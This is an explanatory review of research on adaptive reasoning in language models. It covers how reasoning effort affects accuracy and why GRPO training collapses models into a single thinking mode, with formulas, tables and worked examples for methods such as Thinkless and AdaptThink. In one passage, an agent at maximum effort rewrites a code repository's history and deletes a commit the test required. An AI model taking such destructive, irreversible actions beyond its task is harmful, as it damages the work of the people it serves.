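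Results were similar outside mathematics. On MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the larger model skipped thinking on 16% of the questions, but its responses became 32% shorter overall. Unless the skipped chains of thought would have been unusually long, the model must also have thought more briefly on the rest. Its accuracy barely changed, from 63.4% to 63.6%, while the smaller model's rose from 35.7% to 42.2%.

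Zhang and colleagues also varied the bonus for the smaller model:

| Bonus δ | Change in average accuracy | Change in average length | No-thinking share on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 points | −32.8% | 0.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.01 | +2.8 points | −36.1% | 19.8% | 32.5% |
| 0.02 | +2.9 points | −38.6% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 points | −53.0% | 40.4% | 31.0% |
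| 0.075 | +1.2 points | −52.4% | 64.2% | 29.2% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 points | −64.5% | 83.5% | 26.7% |

The most accurate version had no bonus, and it still skipped thinking on 70% of GSM8K and half of MATH500. Raising the bonus to 0.05 cut length by a further 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. At 0.1, the model was less accurate than before training, which violated the original constraint. The derivation doesn't determine how much accuracy to trade for shorter responses, so anyone who uses the method has to decide.

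### Does more reasoning ever hurt?

If extra reasoning sometimes wasted money but never made answers worse, a model would solve at high effort every problem it solves at low effort. Sun and colleagues' comparison of effort levels tests this. At each level, it included ten attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems and four at each of 198 graduate-level science questions.

More effort usually improved average results. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on AIME rose from 75.7% at low to 96.7% at xhigh, and Kimi K3's accuracy on the science questions rose from 84.2% at low to 94.3% at max. Yet each of the eight models failed at least one terminal task at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. Averages can hide such losses. Inkling solved 16 more science questions at medium than at low, but it failed all four attempts at medium on five questions it had solved at low.

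Luck could explain much of this. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of the 89 terminal tasks, whatever its effort level. It will solve a task at one level and fail it at the next 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), so about eight tasks will appear to be lost and another eight gained. That matches the eight tasks GPT-5.6 Sol lost between high and xhigh. In a follow-up, Sun and colleagues ran 113 long software tasks four times at each level and counted a task as lost only if all four runs failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained seven between high and xhigh, though chance could explain this too.

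A few individual cases look less like luck. An agent that does more has more chances to break something, as happened in a terminal task about cleaning up a code repository. GLM-5.2 passed the task at lower effort. At maximum effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history, which removed a commit that the test required.

Experiments that control the amount of reasoning and measure average accuracy are better evidence of harm than such reversals, which don't establish that effort lowers the chance of success on particular tasks. *Brief Is Better* (2026) did this for function calling, in which a model picks a software function and fills in its inputs. A limit of 32 reasoning tokens raised accuracy by 45% relative to answering directly, but a limit of 256 lowered it below the level with no reasoning. The best limit was 8 to 16 tokens. Choosing from a short list of functions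 leaves little to work out, so this result may not apply to mathematics.

But mathematics can show a similar peak. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with different strengths of length penalty and otherwise matched settings. One penalised version of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while a version with no penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The pattern appeared in many of their comparisons but not all. For one model, the version with no penalty did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

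Their explanation is that longer reasoning makes a model's most common answer right more often, but also makes its individual answers vary more. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times, giving the right answer four times and six different wrong answers once each. A vote among the ten gives the right answer, but a user who receives only one has a 40% chance of getting it. Long reasoning may therefore be worth more to someone who can sample repeatedly and take a vote.

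The effect can also reverse from one model to another. On 200 questions in *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, moving from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol improved on pendulums and got worse at judging loads from patterns of light, but these differences are uncertain because there were only ten questions of each kind. In real-time tasks, time spent reasoning can directly cause failure. *LOLPlay* (2026) had models play the video game League of Legends in real time. OpenAI's Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low and medium effort but six at high effort, where its response time more than doubled. None of the three models completed more tasks at higher effort than at low.

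Longer reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as their reasoning grew, and the researchers had to build special tasks to make accuracy fall. Performance may more often level off than fall. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 at four effort levels on the same agent tasks. Going from low to high effort took 0.99 million more tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to max took another 0.80 million with no measurable gain, and 81% of those tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change. A model acting as judge still classed 66% of the reasoning at max as useful work, so tokens can be useful in that sense without being worth their price.

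### Long answers and wrong answers

Many claims that long reasoning does harm rest on weaker evidence, namely that long answers are more often wrong. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to MATH500 by length into ten equal groups. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time at its best length, in the third and fourth groups, and 44.4% of the time in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking dropped much less, and its 84.4% accuracy in the longest group was a few points below its peak. These drops don't show that longer reasoning causes errors, because hard problems produce both long answers and wrong ones.

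*Re²* (2026) removed part of this problem by sampling 128 answers to each question, and longer answers to the same question were still less accurate. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a model that starts badly tends to write more as it tries to recover. The further it had gone down a wrong path, the less likely it was to succeed. Cutting such an answer short would save tokens but wouldn't correct it.

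### Why difficulty alone is a poor guide

A common rule for adaptive reasoning is to think briefly about easy questions and at length about hard ones. It relies on extra tokens helping at least as much on harder questions as on easier ones. Wu and colleagues use this assumption to motivate CODA, although they note that the algorithm doesn't require it. During training, CODA samples 16 answers to each question. It lowers the reward for long correct answers if more than 75% of the samples are right, and raises that reward if fewer than 25% are.

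The results show that CODA can shorten responses to easy questions with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show that longer reasoning on hard questions helps. With a 4-billion-parameter model, CODA cut the average GSM8K response from 722 tokens under ordinary GRPO to 168, while accuracy fell from 90.9% to 90.5%. On AIME 2024, where the bonus for longer reasoning should matter most, responses were 8% shorter than under GRPO and about equally accurate.

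In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by grouping questions by how often Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters solved them. Length made a clear difference mainly on questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell when answers were shorter or longer. Almost any length worked on the easiest questions, and no length worked on the hardest. After the researchers trained the smallest model to write less, it was also more accurate on many questions that it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. A rule based on difficulty would have assigned those questions more reasoning.

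Their own method, CARE, splits the sampled answers to a question into a shorter half and a longer half, and rewards whichever length was more accurate. It doesn't use difficulty to decide which length to reward. If three of the four shorter answers are right and only one of the four longer ones is, CARE rewards shorter answers on that question. Compared with ordinary GRPO, CARE gained up to 4 points on one mathematics competition. It may sometimes reward the wrong length, since the longer answers may be wrong because the model was struggling.

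AdaptThink avoids that confusion because training assigns the mode at random, before the model writes anything. Zhang and colleagues say the choice depends on difficulty, but their reward compares the two modes' results on the same question. It therefore favours no-thinking on questions the model can't solve, as well as on those where thinking does harm. This may be why the smaller model skipped thinking on 40% of the AIME problems and the larger one on only 6%, since more of those problems were too hard for the smaller model. Some of the skipping was probably a mistake, because the version trained without a bonus almost always thought on AIME and scored 3.8 points higher. After training, the model has to predict from the question alone whether thinking will help, and a problem it could solve with 10,000 tokens may look much like one it can't solve at all.

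## Why a reward for the answer alone pushes the model into one mode

AdaptThink forces half of its samples into each mode because the models it starts from almost never skip their chain of thought. Ordinary GRPO often drives a model into one mode even when the model already uses both, instead of keeping whichever mode works better on each question.

Different models can collapse into different modes. In *ARM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5 models to answer in four formats: a direct answer, a short chain of thought, code and a long chain of thought. When they then ran GRPO with a reward for correctness alone, the long chain of thought gradually displaced the other three. In *AdaThinking-E*, by contrast, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that a model that answers questions about documents soon stopped thinking altogether.

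Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between short and long reasoning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In every configuration, the model collapsed into one mode within 30 to 50 training steps. It settled on long reasoning when short answers earned no extra reward, and on short reasoning when the extra reward was too large.

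### One token among thousands

The mode token determines whether the model gives a short or a long answer, but it has little weight in the training update. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and, in its original form, averages the update over the tokens of each response. If $T$ tokens follow the mode token, its weight is $1/(T+1)$, which is about 0.0025 when $T$ is 400 and 0.000125 when $T$ is 8,000. Most of the update therefore changes how the model writes its answers, and at these lengths the choice of the short mode has 20 times the weight of the choice of the long one.

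*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) attributes mode collapse to both effects. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that spreading a reward evenly over a response gives each token of a short response a larger share, which biases the model against reasoning. This explanation is incomplete because each token of a wrong short answer also gets more weight, so the model learns faster from short answers whether they are right or wrong.

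Some versions of GRPO average the loss over all the tokens in a group instead of within each response. Every token then has the same weight, whatever the length of its response, but the mode token is still a tiny part of the total.

### How a small lead grows

Kassenaar and colleagues describe the choice of mode as self-reinforcing. If one mode earns slightly more reward, training makes it more likely, so the next batch contains more of its responses and training reinforces it again. The favoured mode also gets more practice, so its answers may improve faster. According to Kassenaar and colleagues, only a policy that always uses one mode is stable under this kind of training.

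When the reward depends only on correctness, training usually favours long reasoning early on. Suppose both modes always solve 90 of 100 questions, and long reasoning does better on the other ten. On the 90 easy questions, neither mode gains an advantage, because a right answer gets the same reward whether it takes 200 tokens or 5,000. Only the ten hard questions produce a difference in reward, and it favours long reasoning. The model uses the same weights for every question, so a preference learned on the hard ones can spread to the easy ones. This probably happened in the ARM experiment, where Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the long format's higher accuracy.

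The same pressure appears even when the model can't choose its mode. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO while the software held them in no-thinking mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Among responses to the same question, those that training favoured looked more like the model's own thinking.

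Countdown is an unusual case because extra reasoning hardly helps. Correct solutions take about 300 tokens at both of the puzzle's difficulty levels, and Kassenaar and colleagues found that more tokens didn't help on the puzzles the model failed. The modes differed so little in accuracy that the model adopted whichever one the reward constants favoured. A stronger penalty on the overused mode didn't maintain the split between modes.

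### Groups that teach nothing about the choice

GRPO trains a model by comparing its answers to the same question, so it can compare the two modes only when a group of answers contains both. With eight answers per question, fewer than 1% of groups contain only one mode if the model uses each mode half the time. That share rises to 17% if the model uses one mode for 80% of its answers, 66% at 95%, and 92% at 99%. The comparison is most needed when the model is close to using only one mode, but few groups allow it by then.

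A mode bonus doesn't help in these groups. If all eight answers are in no-thinking mode and each earns an extra 0.05, the group's mean rises by 0.05 too, so every advantage stays the same. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore apply their correction for overused modes to the advantage, after subtracting the mean.

Comparing the two modes is also unreliable when a group has only one or two answers in the rarer mode. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that gets 13 of 15 answers right with thinking and its only answer without thinking right. The success rates are 87% and 100%, so a simple comparison favours not thinking. But even if answers without thinking were right only 60% of the time, their measured success rate would be 100% in 60% of groups with one such answer.

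When the reward depends only on the answer, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, even if the group mixes modes evenly, because every advantage is zero. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened when they trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 200 Python problems with four attempts per problem. Over the course of training, every advantage was zero in 74% of the groups, and 83% of the responses earned no reward. The model made almost no progress for about the first 600 steps.

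Most of those groups must have been all wrong. Only 17% of the responses earned any reward, so at most 17% of groups could have been all correct, which leaves at least 57% of groups all wrong. The failures were also concentrated in particular problems. If every attempt had the same 17% chance of success, about 47% of groups would have been unanimous instead of 74%. A stronger model or easier problems would change these proportions.

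All-right and all-wrong groups both produce no update, but they have different implications for which mode to use. If a group contains both modes and every answer is right, the short answers achieved the same result with fewer tokens, but the outcome reward gives them no credit for this. If every answer is wrong, neither mode has been shown to work, and the best choice may be to give up early.

### Thinkless: the mode token gets its own weight

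Thinkless, which Fang and colleagues released in May 2025, is a good example because they trained the same kind of model with and without a remedy for collapse. The model starts every response with one of two special mode tokens, one for short answers and one for long reasoning.

The model first has to learn what the two tokens mean. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on one long and one short answer to each question, so it learned to produce both kinds with similar probability. The long answers came from the full DeepSeek-R1 and the short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that gives concise solutions. After this warm-up on the largest of three datasets they tried, the model solved 83.6% of MATH500 when forced to reason at length, averaging 6,209 tokens per answer, and 72.8% when forced to be brief, averaging 989 tokens.

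Reinforcement learning then taught the model when to use each mode. The reward was 1 for a correct short answer, $1-\gamma$ for a correct long one and −1 for any wrong answer, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the preference for brevity. This is an outcome reward with a small bonus for the short mode. Training ran for 600 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Each step used 128 questions, with eight answers to each. Fang and colleagues subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

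Within 120 steps of ordinary GRPO, long responses fell to fewer than 10 of the 1,024 sampled at each step. The model chose short answers for both easy and hard questions.

Their remedy, Decoupled GRPO, separates the mode token from the rest of the response. Let $\mathcal{L}_0$ be the mode token's term in the training objective and $\mathcal{L}_1, \dots, \mathcal{L}_T$ the terms of the tokens after it. The two versions are

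$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{1}{T+1}\left(\mathcal{L}_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_t\right) \qquad \text{decoupled: } \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_0 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_t$$

The mode token's weight, $\alpha$, no longer depends on the length of the response. Fang and colleagues set it to 1/1000, which is about the weight ordinary GRPO already gives the mode token in a short answer of 1,000 tokens, a typical length on MATH500 after the warm-up. The change mainly affects long answers, whose mode tokens get about six times their former weight. Treating the two modes equally therefore seems to matter more than strengthening the signal overall.

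A much larger weight, $\alpha = 0.5$, made the model settle on its choices too quickly. It assigned questions to long reasoning because its short answers were poor early in training, even though more practice could have improved them.

With the smaller weight, the share of long responses first rose, because long reasoning was more accurate, and then fell as the short answers improved. The accuracy of the long responses declined late in training, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the model using long reasoning only for the hardest questions.

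The table gives their main results. Each cell shows accuracy, average tokens and, for the systems that choose whether to use long reasoning, the share of questions on which they used it. Minerva Algebra is a set of algebra problems. The routers choose between a reasoning model and a standard one.

| System | AIME 2024 | Minerva Algebra | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 28.0%; 18,063 | 95.8%; 3,029 | 86.1%; 5,675 | 83.5%; 1,919 |
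| Concise model (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) | 11.3%; 1,128 | 91.8%; 586 | 76.0%; 721 | 85.7%; 447 |
| Random router | 14.7%; 8,093; 56% | 92.1%; 1,736; 49% | 76.1%; 3,096; 48% | 82.1%; 1,086; 51% |
| 7B model as router | 16.7%; 9,296; 47% | 92.5%; 795; 6% | 79.5%; 2,748; 25% | 85.9%; 563; 2% |
| Thinkless | 27.3%; 7,099; 100% | 94.6%; 1,144; 26% | 81.8%; 2,555; 52% | 84.2%; 624; 13% |

Thinkless beat the 7-billion-parameter router on three of the four sets, most clearly on AIME, where the router sent more than half of the questions to the weaker model. But on GSM8K, the router was more accurate and its answers were shorter. It sent nearly everything to the concise model, which scores 85.7% on its own, so the router's advantage came almost entirely from that model's answers rather than from good routing. The token counts also leave out the compute needed to run the router on each question.

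Thinkless used its long reasoning mode on every AIME question, so it saved tokens there only because its long responses were much shorter than the original model's. On MATH500, it used fewer than half as many tokens as the original model, but its accuracy was 4.3 points lower.

A later comparison by Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, is less favourable to Thinkless. On MATH500, Thinkless spent nearly the same amount of computation at all five difficulty levels. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, it used 1,799 tokens per response, three times as many as the original model, though it also solved more problems. Shim and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and token counts for the same model vary considerably between papers. Still, a model can avoid collapse and use both modes without matching its effort closely to the difficulty of the question.

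### A simplified calculation of the drift

Ordinary GRPO pushed Thinkless towards short answers even though long ones were more accurate. The simplified calculation below helps explain why by separating the effect of response length from that of the reward. It does not come from any of these papers.

Suppose the model gives a short answer of $L_s$ tokens with probability $p$ and a long answer of $L_l$ tokens with probability $1-p$. Let $D$ be the average reward of short answers minus that of long ones. The group's mean reward lies between these two averages, closer to that of the more common mode, so short answers have an average advantage of $(1-p)D$ and long ones $-pD$.

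Training on a short answer changes the model's score for the short option in proportion to $1-p$, and training on a long answer changes it in proportion to $-p$. (These factors come from the softmax, the standard formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities.) Each response has a weight of 1 divided by its length. Multiplying frequency, weight, advantage and effect for each mode, and adding the results, gives the average push on the short option:

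$$p\cdot\frac{1}{L_s}\cdot(1-p)D\cdot(1-p) \;+\; (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{L_l}\cdot(-pD)\cdot(-p) \;=\; p(1-p)\,D\left[\frac{1-p}{L_s}+\frac{p}{L_l}\right]$$

With short answers of 400 tokens and long ones of 8,000, the terms are:

| Share of short answers $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Term in brackets | Push for each unit of $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.00238 | 0.000113 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00131 | 0.000328 |
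| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.00024 | 0.000012 |

The factor $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as $p$ nears 0 or 1, so a model that has nearly collapsed into either mode changes slowly. The term in brackets is about ten times smaller at 95% short answers than at 5%, so for the same difference in reward, the model leaves an almost all-short state about ten times more slowly than an almost all-long one. This is because leaving the almost all-short state depends largely on the rare long responses, whose mode tokens have very little weight.

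This partly supports Fang and colleagues' explanation that short responses dominate the updates. If the difference in reward fluctuates from batch to batch, a model could easily switch to short answers and take a long time to return to long ones. But the term in brackets is always positive, so the direction of the push depends only on $D$. If long answers earn more on average, the formula predicts a drift towards long answers, however unequal the lengths are.

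That doesn't fit the collapse in Thinkless. Long answers were more accurate after the warm-up, and the decoupled version moved towards them at first. Since ordinary GRPO moved towards short answers instead, something the formula leaves out must have reversed the direction.

One candidate is the variation in length within each mode. As Kassenaar and colleagues note, wrong answers tend to be markedly longer than right ones. Their mode tokens therefore have less weight, which softens the punishment for being wrong. Suppose the model uses each mode half the time, and short answers are right 60% of the time and long ones 70%. Right and wrong short answers have 300 and 600 tokens, and right and wrong long ones have 6,000 and 12,000. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.65, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. The average advantage divided by length is then

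$$\text{short: } \frac{0.6\times0.35}{300}-\frac{0.4\times0.65}{600}=+0.00027 \qquad \text{long: } \frac{0.7\times0.35}{6000}-\frac{0.3\times0.65}{12000}=+0.00002$$

Training reinforces both mode tokens, but it reinforces the short one about ten times as strongly, so the model drifts towards short answers even though they are less accurate. The same effect can strengthen a mode even in groups where every response uses that mode. The decoupled loss would remove this effect because it replaces the division by length with a constant $\alpha$, so the push becomes $\alpha\,p(1-p)D$.

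The example lengths are invented, and the calculation leaves out details that could matter. It treats all questions alike, whereas a real model can learn different preferences for different questions. It also omits clipping, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the response tokens, although training on those tokens changes the same weights that choose the mode. Fang and colleagues changed the mode token's overall weight and its dependence on length at the same time, so their experiment can't show which of the two caused the collapse.

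The calculation also suggests a different view of the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw. Their warm-up used one response in each mode for every example, but after it the model thought on only about 10% of questions in two tests, so it probably began reinforcement learning close to the state that training takes longest to leave.

### How the standard deviation magnifies a small difference

Adding a small reward for brevity provides a training signal even when every answer in a group is correct, but the strength of that signal is hard to control because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers to a question are correct, and the four short ones earn 1.00 while the four long ones earn 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as they would be with a bonus of 0.05.

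The rarer mode can get an even larger advantage. If only one of the eight correct answers is short, the mean is 0.9825 and the standard deviation is about 0.0066. The short answer then has an advantage of +2.65 and each long one has −0.38. These are the same advantages as when only one of the eight answers is correct.

The size of the difference in reward cancels out. Let a fraction $q$ of the answers earn the higher reward and the rest earn $g$ less. The higher reward is $(1-q)g$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $g\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the advantage is

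$$\frac{(1-q)\,g}{g\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

A difference of 0.02 therefore has the same effect as a difference of 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, the division leaves just the sign of the difference. In larger groups, a rare answer can get a larger advantage. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in a group is right, the division enlarges the advantages nearly threefold in a group of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

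Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same result for a penalty on length. If every answer in a group is right and each unnecessary token lowers the reward by $\beta$, then $\beta$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels unless it is so small that the constant added to avoid dividing by zero matters. Halving the penalty to protect accuracy therefore barely changes the pressure to be brief in these groups.

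The penalty still matters in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When Chang and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO, a penalty of 0.0002 per token gave 4.0% higher accuracy than a penalty of 0.0005, but a 4.4% smaller reduction in length.

Training can discourage a correct answer even when some answers in the group are wrong. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers a group with 15 right answers out of 16. If 14 of them earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, a length penalty of 0.07 is enough to put the remaining right answer below the group's mean, so training makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't prevent this, because it changes only the size of the advantage.

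Kassenaar and colleagues address this by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. The group with rewards of 1.00 and 0.98 then has advantages of +0.01 and −0.01, while a group with four right and four wrong answers has advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Chang and colleagues instead use the method from *DAPO* to discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This prevents small differences in length from dominating, but it also removes the questions on which the model could most safely learn to be brief.

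Experiments on ordinary training for accuracy disagree about how much the division matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on Countdown from 85% to 60%, but a 3-billion-parameter model scored 84% without it and 86% with it. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), four variants of GRPO with different normalisation differed by at most four percentage points on GSM8K. These experiments always reward a right answer one full point more than a wrong one, so they don't measure how much the division amplifies a small mode bonus. That amplification probably doesn't explain the collapse in Thinkless, because Fang and colleagues had already left out the division.

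## Methods that keep both modes in use

Mode collapse has several causes, and each remedy removes only some of them. Thinkless gives the mode token a weight that doesn't depend on the length of the response, and AdaptThink forces half of the samples into each mode. Later methods change the bonus, the balance between modes, the model's confidence in its choice or the training data. Most of them prevent collapse. Showing that the model reasons on the right questions is harder, because a model that chose modes at random would also keep both in use.

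### Changing how much the mode token counts

In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) multiply the mode token's term in the update by a constant, so that it counts for more in a long response. They also reduce the advantage that short responses get from division by length. Finally, they add the bonus for correct short answers after GRPO has calculated the advantages, so it can't push a correct long answer below the group's mean. But the bonus also applies when every answer in a group is short and correct, which pushes the model further towards short answers.

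*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) trains only the mode token in the reinforcement learning stage. The model writes eight answers to each question in each mode, and the reward for choosing a mode is its number of correct answers. The advantage compares this number with the same mode's results on the other questions in the batch. Each mode's advantages therefore average zero, so training does not favor either mode across the batch as a whole.

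This design has two side effects. Kim and colleagues multiply the reward for short answers by 1.0625, but the mean and standard deviation of those rewards grow by the same factor, so the bonus cancels out. The design also never compares the two modes directly on the same question. If a question is unusually hard in both modes, both choices get a negative advantage, and the result may not favour thinking even if thinking works better.

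Kim and colleagues estimate that their method needs about 2% of the computation of AdaptThink, mostly because it trains on 1,000 questions instead of 40,000. Updating every token on those 1,000 questions would still need only about 3.5% by the same estimate. Updating a single token mainly saves memory, lowering the estimated peak for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 147 to 41 gigabytes. With their method, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 77.6% on MATH500 and 25.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 82.0% and 31.0% with AdaptThink.

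### A router with three modes

Kassenaar and colleagues trained a model to choose between Short and Long modes on Countdown, but responses labelled Short came to average about 1,000 tokens, as many as those labelled Long. Separating the modes with a hard limit didn't help, because their accuracy stayed almost the same at both difficulty levels.

For their next attempt, they switched to competition mathematics, where difficulty varies more, and had the model start each response with NoThink, Short or Long. A NoThink answer must arrive within 1,024 tokens and a Short one within 3,000, or it counts as wrong. NoThink permits a little reasoning, so it isn't quite the no-thinking mode of other methods. If $L$ is the number of tokens after the mode token, a correct answer earns

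$$r = \begin{cases} 1.3 \times 0.99984^{L} & \text{NoThink} \\ 1.2 \times 0.99994^{L} & \text{Short} \\ 1.0 & \text{Long} \end{cases}$$

Among correct answers, NoThink gets the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. A wrong answer gets 0, and a response without a mode token gets −0.5.

The original model never writes these mode tokens by itself. For the first 45 of 90 training steps, the trainer therefore forces two of the eight answers to each question into each mode and leaves the other two free. It also adds a balance term to each answer's advantage after subtracting the group's mean:

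$$A_i \leftarrow A_i + \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - f_i\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of freely chosen responses that use the same mode as answer $i$. Suppose 70% of these responses are Long, 20% Short and 10% NoThink. One group has a correct NoThink answer of 500 tokens and seven Long answers, six of them correct. The NoThink answer gets a reward of 1.20, the correct Long answers get 1.00 each and the wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.90. The NoThink answer's advantage is 1.20 − 0.90 = +0.30, and the balance term adds 0.333 − 0.10 = 0.233, which raises it to about +0.53.

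The same formula would lower each Long answer's advantage by 0.37, but the trainer doesn't apply this correction. It raises the advantage only of correct answers and lowers it only for wrong ones. It exempts wrong Long answers because Long has to handle the hardest problems. The balance term therefore never discourages a Long answer. If every response were Long, the term would have no effect, so training relies on the forced warm-up to prevent a complete collapse into long reasoning.

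Later in training, Kassenaar and colleagues removed most of these supports. From step 60, every correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the balance term faded to zero between steps 60 and 85. At step 90, the model still used NoThink for about 20% of its responses, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. This is encouraging, but the model had trained for only five steps without the balance term, and the collapses on Countdown took 30 to 50 steps.

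The accuracy and average token counts in the table are means over three training runs with different random seeds. The single-mode models had the same training data but always used one mode.

| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6%; 4,796 | 83.1%; 1,930 | 24.8%; 12,266 |
| NoThink only | 66.8%; 1,096 | 75.7%; 336 | 12.1%; 3,768 |
| Short only | 72.7%; 2,030 | 75.6%; 440 | 19.2%; 7,259 |
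| Long only | 80.2%; 4,507 | 83.7%; 1,665 | 26.4%; 11,881 |
| Three-mode router | 78.2%; 2,811 | 78.1%; 459 | 24.9%; 10,716 |

On MATH500, the router used 41% fewer tokens than the original model and lost 1.4 points of accuracy. It was not trained on GSM8K or AIME. On GSM8K, it used 76% fewer tokens but lost 5 points, a large loss given that the original model's reasoning there was already fairly short. On AIME, it used 13% fewer tokens with no overall loss of accuracy.

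A target of one third for each mode is arbitrary, since the right shares depend on the questions. *Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a balance rule that also depends on accuracy. The rule penalises a mode if the model overused it in the previous batch and the other mode was clearly more accurate. If one mode has almost disappeared, it penalises the dominant mode regardless of accuracy. Switch-Reasoner also has the model answer each training question several times in both modes, and rewards it for choosing the mode that did clearly better.

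The per-question comparison made a large difference for one of the two models trained on 11 image tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model's use of thinking fell from 85.7% to 51.5%, while its average score rose from 70.8 to 71.6. The 8-billion-parameter model thought slightly more with the comparison than without it, and its score barely changed.

### Rewarding uncertainty first and certainty later

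Wang and colleagues prevent the model from committing to a mode too early. Their method, AdaThinking-E, gives the mode token its own reward, based on how uncertain the model is about its choice. The measure is entropy, written $H$, which is 1 when the two modes are equally likely and 0 when the model is sure of one. At step $k$ of $K$, the reward is

$$E = w\left[(1-\alpha)H + \alpha(1-H)\right] + p_{\text{think}} + p_{\text{no}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,10\,(0.4-k/K)}}$$

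The last two terms of $E$ are the probabilities of the two mode tokens, and they discourage the model from starting with anything else. The value of $\alpha$ rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so training rewards uncertainty at first and certainty later. With a weight $w$ of 1, the part in brackets develops as follows:

| Training completed | $\alpha$ | Reward for a 50–50 choice | Reward for a 90–10 choice |
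|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Entropy doesn't indicate which mode is better, so $w$ has to provide that information. It is larger for the mode that did better on the question. When the two modes did about the same, $w$ is meant to favour thinking if both did badly and no-thinking if both did well, since no-thinking saves tokens.

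Small samples can make this comparison misleading, as in the example of 13 out of 15 correct with thinking and 1 out of 1 without. Wang and colleagues add a correction for cases where both modes are highly accurate and the model strongly prefers one. It adds ten times each mode's share of the samples to that mode's weight, which is 9.4 for thinking and 0.6 for no-thinking in this example. After rescaling, thinking has twice the weight of no-thinking. The correction avoids a decision based on a single answer, but it also reinforces the model's existing preference for thinking on a question where no-thinking may work just as well.

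Wang and colleagues tested the schedule on ChartQA, a set of fairly easy questions about charts, and OCR-Reasoning, a harder set that requires reasoning about text in images.

| Training | ChartQA accuracy | ChartQA thinking | OCR-Reasoning accuracy | OCR-Reasoning thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 87.6% | 9.2% | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Uncertainty rewarded throughout | 88.1% | 75.6% | 23.7% | 48.4% |
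| Certainty rewarded throughout | 87.8% | 0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Switch after 60% of training | 88.9% | 39.3% | 26.7% | 83.8% |
| Switch after 40% of training | 89.1% | 24.3% | 26.5% | 61.9% |

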